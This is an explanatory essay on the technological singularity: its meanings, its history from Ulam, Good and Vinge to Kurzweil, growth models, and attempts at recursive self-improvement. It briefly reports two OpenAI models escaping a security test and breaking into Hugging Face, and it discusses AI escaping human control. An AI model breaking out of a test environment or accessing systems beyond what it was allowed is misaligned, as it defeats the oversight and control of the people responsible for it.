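# The technological singularity: its origins in recursive self-improvement and its promotion by companies and governments

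## What the technological singularity is

The technological singularity is a supposed point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technological change. In the version most people now mean, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. Machines become good enough at AI research to design better machines, which design better ones still, until the people who began the process can no longer follow it. For most of its history, the idea was confined to science fiction, futurism and a small part of philosophy. In 2026, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and his rival Elon Musk said that the singularity had begun. By November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, described something like this as the view of Silicon Valley's leaders. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports objections from several researchers. Stuart Russell,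 a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the claim, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that rapid progress is not itself the singularity.

Statements by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, show that much of this dispute is about what the word means. In May 2026 Clark put the chance of an AI system that could train a more powerful successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In October he told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here", as Asianet Newsable quoted him in *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). Clark may have changed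 his mind in those five months, but a simpler reading is that in October he meant something weaker: AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology allows better AI. People take part in that loop at every step. If the word refers only to machines that improve themselves unaided, Clark's own odds from May imply that the singularity had probably not begun.

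Even a shared definition would not end the argument. For *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) asked two South African experts, who agreed on the test but reached different conclusions.

### Models, AGI and superintelligence

The systems at issue are AI models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or sound and compute an output. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what a model outputs for a given input. To train a model, computers run it on enormous quantities of examples, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights a little at a time to reduce that error. When training stops, people use the resulting model.

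In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter base much of their case against Altman on that last step. A model's weights do not change while it runs, so the two OpenAI models that escaped a security test in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. To get a smarter model, OpenAI has to do another training run, which takes new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy.

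That is true of any single model of this kind, but a line of models may still be able to improve itself without any of its members changing, as a species evolves without any animal rewriting its own genes. AI companies mostly mean this indirect kind of self-improvement, in which one model writes code, runs experiments and produces training data for the next. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already help to improve parts of the systems around them, but reply that people start every such loop. This seems the stronger half of their case, though it describes how companies work in 2026, which could change.

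Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (Live Science, 2026) defines it more strictly, as human-level reasoning in any discipline. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the term in this sense when he wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", as *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) pointed out. The term "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in two words, is broader, and has been the US executive branch's official name for AI of every kind since 29 September 2026.

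Both definitions compare machines with people, and Riemer and Peter object that there is no single scale on which to compare them. AI drafts a contract better than nearly anyone but fails at things any child can do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar point in November 2026, after Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). This is a good objection to the claim that AI has overtaken people in general. It is a weaker objection to the idea of runaway self-improvement, which requires a machine to be good at AI research. A machine could be very good at that while remaining poor at driving and much else.

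### From self-improvement to singularity

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI increase the capacity to make further improvements. Riley Harris, summarising the philosophical debate, describes a system that is better equipped for each round of improvement than it was for the last, perhaps many times over. A program that tunes itself to play better chess does not improve recursively, because it gets no better at finding further improvements.

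In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the rapid rise in machine ability that recursive self-improvement might cause. The singularity is the supposed result of that explosion. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state. The distinction is helpful because people often use the terms interchangeably, and then mistake evidence of self-improvement for evidence of a singularity. Self-improvement might not cause an explosion, and even if it did, a singularity might not follow.

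AGI could exist without an intelligence explosion, though many writers treat it as the milestone just before one, reasoning that a machine as capable as a person could do an AI researcher's job. Suppose that a company builds an AGI exactly as good at AI research as its own staff and has it improve itself. The first round makes the system 20 per cent faster at research. Further gains are harder to find, so the second round makes it 10 per cent faster, the third 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Although each improvement helps with the next, the system's research speed levels off at about 46 per cent above where it started.

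If instead every round yields 20 per cent and takes the same amount of work, the second round lasts ten months, the third a little over eight, and the rounds keep shortening so that, in theory, infinitely many fit into six years. That is physically impossible. A limit such as the supply of chips or electricity would stop the process first, or the assumption would fail. But the example shows where the word "singularity" comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a discussion of forecasts of the singularity, explains that in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it has grown towards infinity. The outcome in both examples depends on whether the gains shrink from round to round, and knowing that a system has "general intelligence" does not tell us whether they will.

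An intelligence explosion would not necessarily cause a singularity, because AI systems might improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while life outside changed slowly. Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), gave reasons to expect slow change outside: companies would have to redesign how they work, governments would have to acquire expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust systems that kept changing. People who study AI have long disagreed about how abrupt the whole process would be, and they argue over whether its beginning, called "takeoff", would be fast or slow. Fortune (2025) explained takeoff as the moment when AI begins to improve itself.

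Altman expects a slow transformation that begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this view with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sees the singularity as an unmistakable break. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, on Altman's version, every new capability can count as another sign that the singularity has arrived, though it is hard to say what would count as a sign that it has not.

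### An argument and a vision

The idea of the singularity has two histories, one of which is as an argument about machines. Good stated the argument, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described what it implies for predicting the future. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended and attacked it since. Like any argument, it can be judged by its premises and the evidence for or against them.

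In the second sense, the singularity is a vision of a future with very advanced AI, presented to the public as likely or desirable. Kurzweil did the most to popularize this vision, and he predicted human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of humans and machines around 2045. Companies took it up later. Spreading a vision is promotion when the people spreading it stand to gain if others believe it. Calling it promotion does not imply that the vision is false or that its promoters are insincere.

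Companies and governments promote the idea of a singularity partly because it is expensive to test. The only way to find out whether AI research will accelerate itself is to build the systems, which are extremely expensive, so the people who want to build them must persuade others to pay before there is proof. The potential reward is also very large. If an intelligence explosion is possible, whoever starts it might gain a lead that nobody else could close, which gives an investor or a state some reason to act even on a modest probability.

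Axios reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a company founded by Richard Socher, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, with backing and computing power from Google. Discovery Loop plans to automate research and to use the system first on its own designs. The payments company Stripe does not propose to build self-improving AI, but it told its investors in 2026 that it took 1 January as the beginning of the singularity and had run the business on that basis for eight months. According to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (2026), Stripe's executives granted that the term was vague and possibly overused. They pointed to a shift in long-term trends that included a sharp rise in the founding of new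 firms. That shift may be important, but Stripe was using the word to describe a business outlook, and the shift is not direct evidence of whether machines improve themselves.

Governments also hear this vision, often from the people who argue for it. Clark gave his October lecture to hundreds of government and finance officials. He told them about an internal Anthropic forecast that US output would, under certain conditions, reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now, and he asked for international cooperation on "unusual and serious rules" (Report, *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers*, 2026). The lecture was probably a warning, a sales pitch and a forecast to check all at once, and knowing Clark's motives would not show whether the forecast is any good.

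### Three questions to keep apart

People who discuss the singularity often shift between three questions: whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is sound, whether the process is under way, and what effects belief in it has. Evidence about one may not bear on the others.

The argument depends on whether, if machines could do AI research, progress would feed on itself or the problems would get harder faster than the researchers got better. Someone can think an explosion quite possible without thinking that it has started. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, wrote a paper with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The dispute over Altman's remark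 was therefore not between believers in industry and skeptics in universities.

Whether the process is under way depends on what AI systems do now. Axios noted in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Earlier that year, Anthropic said that a system able to design and train its successors on its own did not yet exist and was not inevitable, according to The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current models do not keep learning from experience. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), he compares working with them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom every day is the first day in the job.

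Shivam calls recursive self-improvement a threshold that one can in principle check, since a system either improves itself this way or does not. This seems too simple, because machines can take over AI research gradually, and a laboratory where they do half the work does not clearly fall on either side of the threshold. Recursive self-improvement is still a better thing to look for than dramatic incidents. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman and cited the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI had escaped human control. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, answered that the models had been working on a task that people gave them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Whether or not AI had escaped control, the break-in is poor evidence of self-improvement, because the models were no more capable after it than before.

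Belief in the singularity has effects that can be studied whether or not the singularity happens. If investors buy chips because they expect an intelligence explosion, the money is spent even if no explosion comes, and a law that legislators pass out of fear of superintelligence binds companies either way. Belief can also affect the process itself. When people invest because they expect AI research to automate itself, their money funds the attempt to automate it. Alarm can instead lead people to seek a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the most advanced AI development, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could track it.

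## Three meanings of the word and where each came from

Writers use the word "singularity" for three things. Some mean a limit on prediction, after which people can say little about the future because something smarter than people is shaping it. Some mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines faster and faster. Others mean accelerating change, a speeding up of technology in general that began long before computers. People easily shift from one meaning to another because a single event could fit all three, but claims about each need different evidence. For example, a chart of falling computer prices is evidence about accelerating change, but not about whether a superhuman mind would be unpredictable.

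### A limit on prediction

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in May 1958, in a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how fast technology and ways of living were changing. They seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life in its familiar form "could not continue". Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as a forerunner of his own idea, but says von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds.

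Ulam's sentence is a slightly odd source for the idea of a limit on prediction, because it does not mention prediction. "Could not continue" is also a stronger claim than "nobody could foresee". The sentence's subject, accelerating technology, is closer to what Ray Kurzweil later meant. Still, the phrase "essential singularity" may hint at unpredictability. In mathematics, it means a point near which a function swings between wildly different values without settling towards any of them or towards infinity. Ulam and von Neumann both knew that, and it is a good image for a future that nobody can extrapolate. But "essential" may only have meant "fundamental", and one remembered sentence is weak evidence for either reading.

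Vernor Vinge made unpredictability central to the word's meaning. In a short piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983, he argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole. The idea came partly from his work as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology could really do, used to set their most fantastic ideas millions of years in the future. By Vinge's account, they now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future.

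Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge turned this into an argument. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran such experiments much faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals, and would speed up the creation of even more intelligent minds. Our models of the world would then stop working, and he called that point the singularity. In one place he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and in another he calls the "intellectual runaway" its essence, although someone could build a superhuman mind without causing a runaway.

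Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent.
- Large networks might do so together with their users.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

He suspected that AI was not the easiest of these. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He thought the internet was advancing fastest among the projects that combine people with machines.

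Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades, which led him to expect greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how his forecast could fail. If brains were far more complex than most of his colleagues thought, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Machines would be very powerful but would never reach greater-than-human intelligence. Computing did not stall in that way, which removes one reason to reject his forecast but falls well short of confirming it.

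Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity to explain why a greater intelligence would be unpredictable, and not merely more capable than us. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and plainly thought it would not. The case for unpredictability depends mostly on the strong kind, since a very fast human-like mind would at least want things we recognise. Vinge admitted that he could describe the world after the singularity only by analogy.

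Vinge later distinguished two speeds at which the singularity might happen. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he described a "hard takeoff" that would take less than 100 hours, come without obvious warning signs, and feel to people something like a natural disaster. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, but was more hopeful about a "soft takeoff", which he associated with Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. However, a soft takeoff leaves people time to watch and plan, which is hard to reconcile with the sudden failure of all their models.

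### An intelligence explosion

In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how he thought people would build such a machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of them in human form, so Good concluded that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

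Science would then develop explosively, which Good defined as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition doesn't require growth to become infinite. He guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and in that case he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. An editor of the volume cautioned that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

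The famous version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His definition already makes the machine better than any person at AI research, so he did not have to show this separately. His conclusion also requires each improvement to lead to enough further improvement, which does not follow from the definition.

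Good called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the sentence without that condition, which makes it sound like a promise. The condition is strange because Good relied on the machine to tell us how to control it. Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that it would change society in ways nobody could imagine. He therefore also believed in a limit on prediction, but he saw it as a result of the explosion rather than its definition.

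Good had predecessors. In 1949, von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can each build something more complex, and that this process can become "explosive". Muehlhauser calls this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann, whose conversation Ulam remembered, so came close to two of the three meanings, apparently without connecting them. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon exceed human powers and that we should expect them to take control.

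Mahendra Prasad traces the idea further back, crediting the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician, with the first hypothesis and mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. Condorcet anticipated the feedback, but in people who use better knowledge to improve their own faculties rather than in machines. Others point to John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which machines create their own superior successors. As fiction, the story did not have to explain why they would succeed.

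### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Good gave no equation for his explosion. Others did, and the result depends heavily on whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic.

Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, growing from 1 to 2 by year four, to 4 by year eight and to 8 by year twelve. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time and the quantity eventually passes any number you choose but is never infinite. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first still takes four years, but the second takes two, the third one, and the fourth six months. This is hyperbolic growth, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight years.

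| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | infinite |
| 12 | 8 | no value |

After two years, the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33. Someone measuring them then would have trouble telling them apart and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the exponential one grows faster.

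Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, showed how machine researchers could produce the hyperbolic kind. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of learning, started his clock at the point where a year or more of spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. Call the size of that community, people and machines together, *c*, with *c* = 1 at the start. Call the computing power that a dollar buys *x*, and the yearly spending on machines *R*. He made two assumptions:

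- Spending adds to the community, and adds more as computers get cheaper: d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*.
- Computers get cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community: d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. He chose the constant *A* so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

Together these give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because *c* is squared, doubling it once it is large makes it grow about four times as fast, so the next doubling takes about half as long, as the right-hand column of the table shows. *R* = 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to all the human computer scientists. Under these assumptions, *c* reaches infinity in under five years with *R* = 1. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21.

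Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. From then on, spending $10 million a year would lead to what he called the "infinity point" in about 11 years, which puts it around 2036. This assumed that someone had built a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person. He thought the theory needed for that could take 1 to 50 years.

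He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he settled for growth of at least a hundredfold. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, space travel and computers all arriving in a single year. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that the next ones would be discovered. It also seems generous to assume that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, however hard the remaining problems are.

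In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) gets the same result from fewer assumptions. He assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people produce the knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-standing trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed, growth becomes hyperbolic.

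In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) worked out how strong the feedback has to be. He let a quantity *x* grow at a rate equal to some power of itself. When the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential and *x* always stays finite. When the power exceeds 1, however slightly, *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens at time 1 for a power of 2, at time 10 for a power of 1.1, and at time 100 for a power of 1.01. It would be very difficult to measure AI research precisely enough to distinguish a power of 1.01 from 1.

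### Accelerating change

Moravec had come to the subject through hardware. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls trying to make a computer see in the early 1970s and finding the machine far too weak for even that one task. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, maintained that existing computers were good enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec came to think that AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got access to faster machines, a position he defended in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* If that is right, you can forecast AI progress from the trend in computer speed, which you could not do if progress depended mainly on new ideas.

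The lines did not give stable dates for AI itself. In a message to a mailing list, Finney (1999) pointed out that Moravec had predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Finney also noted that Moravec now expected human-level machines by 2040. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier dates were for hardware and the later one was for intelligence. But forecasting one from the other is a problem because someone who owns a fast enough computer may still not know what to run on it.

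*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) generalised the trend to technology as a whole. It proposes a law with two parts. People use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so progress speeds up. And as a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Most of that happened before anyone made an integrated circuit, so the trend is older than Moore's law.

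From this he moved to progress in general, whose rate he said was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would therefore contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. You can reproduce the figure by adding 20 years' worth for the first decade, 40 for the second, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress" in technology as a whole, as they can calculations per second per dollar.

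His mathematical model of computing is better defined. In it, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which gives an ordinary exponential. When Kurzweil adds spending that also grows exponentially, he gets a double exponential, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. For example, something that doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth would be 32,768 times its original size after forty years, and about two billion times after fifty. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but a double exponential never does. Kurzweil writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the break appears only to people with today's limited brains.

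He also calls the model conservative, because it assumes that innovations add to computing power, when they tend to multiply it. He does not seem to have followed this up. If knowledge multiplies computing power, his equations become Moravec's, which reach infinity at a finite date. The additive assumption therefore determines which kind of growth he gets and whether the model has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

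The essay predicted that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain by about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined by about 2049. Kurzweil added that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a human brain in detail and copy its design, and he expected robots the size of blood cells to make such a scan possible by 2030. The leading AI systems of the 2020s were instead trained on text and images, so he was wrong about the likeliest method, even if his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity turn out to be right. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 we will have multiplied our intelligence "a billion fold". He presents this as inevitable, but past trends in computing prices are not enough to show that it is.

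### Objections to Kurzweil's curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objects that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as it approaches a limit. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. For example, a curve that starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five years, while an exponential reaches 32. A forecaster at that point would have no reason to suspect that growth will level off. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768.

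Kurzweil had already answered a version of this. He agreed that each particular technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But when one method runs out, he argued, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and the series of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. By his count, this had happened four times in computing. As for resources, he thought that physical limits on computation would not matter in this century. His reply works well as history but is weaker as a law, because it requires a successor to arrive in time every time, and the evidence is four cases in one unusually successful industry. Solomonoff, who had the same evidence, described his own confidence as faith.

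Other critics challenged Kurzweil's chart of great events, which he used to argue that the acceleration goes back to the beginning of life. It plots milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the personal computer by how long ago each happened and how long it was until the next. On logarithmic scales they fall roughly along a straight line towards the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, noticed that such a chart always points to "now", no matter when it is drawn. Its horizontal axis counts back from the present, so a Victorian could have ended the same chart with the railway and the telegraph and seen the same acceleration towards the 1850s. The "knee" that people see in exponential curves is also a product of how the chart is drawn, and it moves when the scale changes.

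The biologist P. Z. Myers complained that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil responded by plotting milestones from 15 other sources, which lay along much the same line. That fairly answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but everyone who compiles such a list knows more about the last century than about the Cambrian period, and so will tend to divide recent history more finely. Kelly's and Myers's objections do little to weaken the chart of 49 computers, which shows a measured quantity whose doubling time shrank.

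The economist Robert Gordon looked for the acceleration in economic output and found that measured growth had slowed around 1970, then slowed further after the financial crisis of 2008. Computers improved enormously in those decades, so fast progress in computing evidently does not guarantee fast progress in everything else. This is a problem only for the idea of accelerating change in general. An intelligence explosion requires only that AI research speed up, so it could still begin in an economy that was barely growing.

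 An intelligence explosion could still begin in an economy that was barely growing, because it requires only that AI research speed up.

Robin Hanson, another economist, compiled growth rates in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). Over the last few centuries, population had doubled roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and scientific progress every 15. Computing power had doubled every two years for half a century. Hanson asked what it would take for a technology to make the economy grow as fast as computing power, as some enthusiasts expected.

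Hanson's later work on the very long run suggests that growth was exponential and steady for long periods, with abrupt jumps between them, rather than following Kurzweil's smooth acceleration or a hyperbola. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The first jump multiplied the growth rate by almost 280 and the second by 60. If a third were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two jumps are very little to generalise from, and the figures for prehistory are mostly guesswork. Hanson thought the pattern only weak evidence that another jump was coming. Still, his record is a useful corrective to Gordon's as well as to Kurzweil's, because someone who studied the thousand years of growth before the industrial revolution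 would have found no warning of it.

### Where the three senses conflict

In a blog post for MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people were mashing three schools of thought into one. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims fit together well enough: technology builds on itself, minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and such minds could make themselves smarter still. The strong claims tend to contradict each other:

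- Accelerating change: technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive.
- The limit on prediction, which he calls the "event horizon": the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion: each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the machines far exceed us.

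Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. Nobody can do that if the strong claim about prediction is true, and the forecast is much too slow if the strong claim about the explosion is true, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors would make progress faster than the human engineers whose pace Moore's law describes. This objection seems right, and it applies to Kurzweil. He says that progress will "rupture our ability to follow it", but also that we can make meaningful statements about life afterwards, and he makes many of them.

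The conflict between the explosion and the limit on prediction is less sharp. You can sometimes predict what a superior mind will achieve without predicting how, if you know its goal. The argument for the limit is that you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to predict its moves, but even a poor player can predict that it will win. We know Deep Blue's goal but might not know a superhuman AI's, so Vinge's claim survives in the weaker form that how much we could predict would depend on how well we understood the machine's goals.

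The same event can count as a singularity under one meaning and not under another. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine better than any scientist at every intellectual task, but improving it requires long experiments and new factories, so its successor takes twenty years and the one after that takes thirty. This would be neither an intelligence explosion nor accelerating change. It would still be a singularity according to the passage where Vinge treats superhuman intelligence as the essence, but not according to the one where he treats the runaway as the essence.

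Within ten years, people might get nearly free energy, a cure for ageing and factories that assemble goods atom by atom, without anybody or anything becoming more intelligent. Ulam's sentence describes such an upheaval rather well, since human affairs as we know them could hardly continue. Vinge explicitly excludes it, writing that without superhuman minds we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If the new biology also made people cleverer, that would be a singularity on Vinge's definition, even without AI. It would also be an intelligence explosion if the cleverer people used their abilities to find further enhancements. Yudkowsky's own example of this feedback is people with brain implants who design the next generation of implants.

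Finally, suppose that computing improves along Kurzweil's curve for another fifty years, that machines overtake people on the date he gave, and that forecasters keep getting the important things right before and after. Kurzweil would have good reason to say that the singularity had come, but Vinge would not, because nobody's models had failed. Whether there had been an intelligence explosion would depend on what was driving the curve. We couldn't tell from its smoothness, because hyperbolic growth is smooth too. Anyone who knows the formula behind the table above can calculate the value on the last day of year seven, or an hour before the end of year eight.

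## Recursive self-improvement: what counts and what has been measured

An improvement to an AI system is recursive only if it makes the system better at producing further improvements. A change that made a model better at finding and testing further changes would therefore count, even if the model got no better at anything else. A growth curve does not show what caused the growth, so determining whether AI is improving itself requires examining how people and machines do the work of improving it.

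### Seed AI, Gödel machines and the wider loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts out just good enough at understanding its own design to improve it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy later distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. A program that searches for better neural network designs is an example of weak self-improvement. It finds better networks, but the gains shrink because its search method stays the same. In strong self-improvement, the method itself improves. Zhang and colleagues class nearly all current systems as weak, and they know of no system in use that has convincingly reached the strong level.

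The strictest design for strong self-improvement is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help it achieve its goal. It starts with a formal description of its own code, the computer it runs on and its goal. One part of the program searches for proofs. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search, the program makes the change. The rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, which makes the design recursive.

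Almost nothing that AI researchers do comes with a proof. Nobody can prove in advance, for example, that a new training method will make a language model better at research. People who build self-improving systems in practice have therefore given up Schmidhuber's guarantee and test each change instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system for improving a coding agent, which is a language model together with ordinary software that gives it tools and instructions for using them. The system keeps an archive of versions of the agent. It picks one, has it edit its own software, runs the edited version on a set of programming problems, and adds it to the archive if it still works. Its developers reported in 2025 that the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent that solves the problems also writes the next edit, so getting better at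 programming should help it improve itself further. This makes the system recursive in a narrow sense, but people chose the problems, and the language model's weights never changed.

Systems that work without an outside test tend to stall. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own answer, and the gains level off after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. The stalling is well documented, and Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that it happens because current models cannot simulate and examine their own workings well enough to know what to change. Models that train on the output of earlier models can also degrade from one generation to the next, because rarer patterns in the data disappear. Zhang and colleagues treat this degradation as a separate problem, since it would affect even a system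 that understood itself perfectly.

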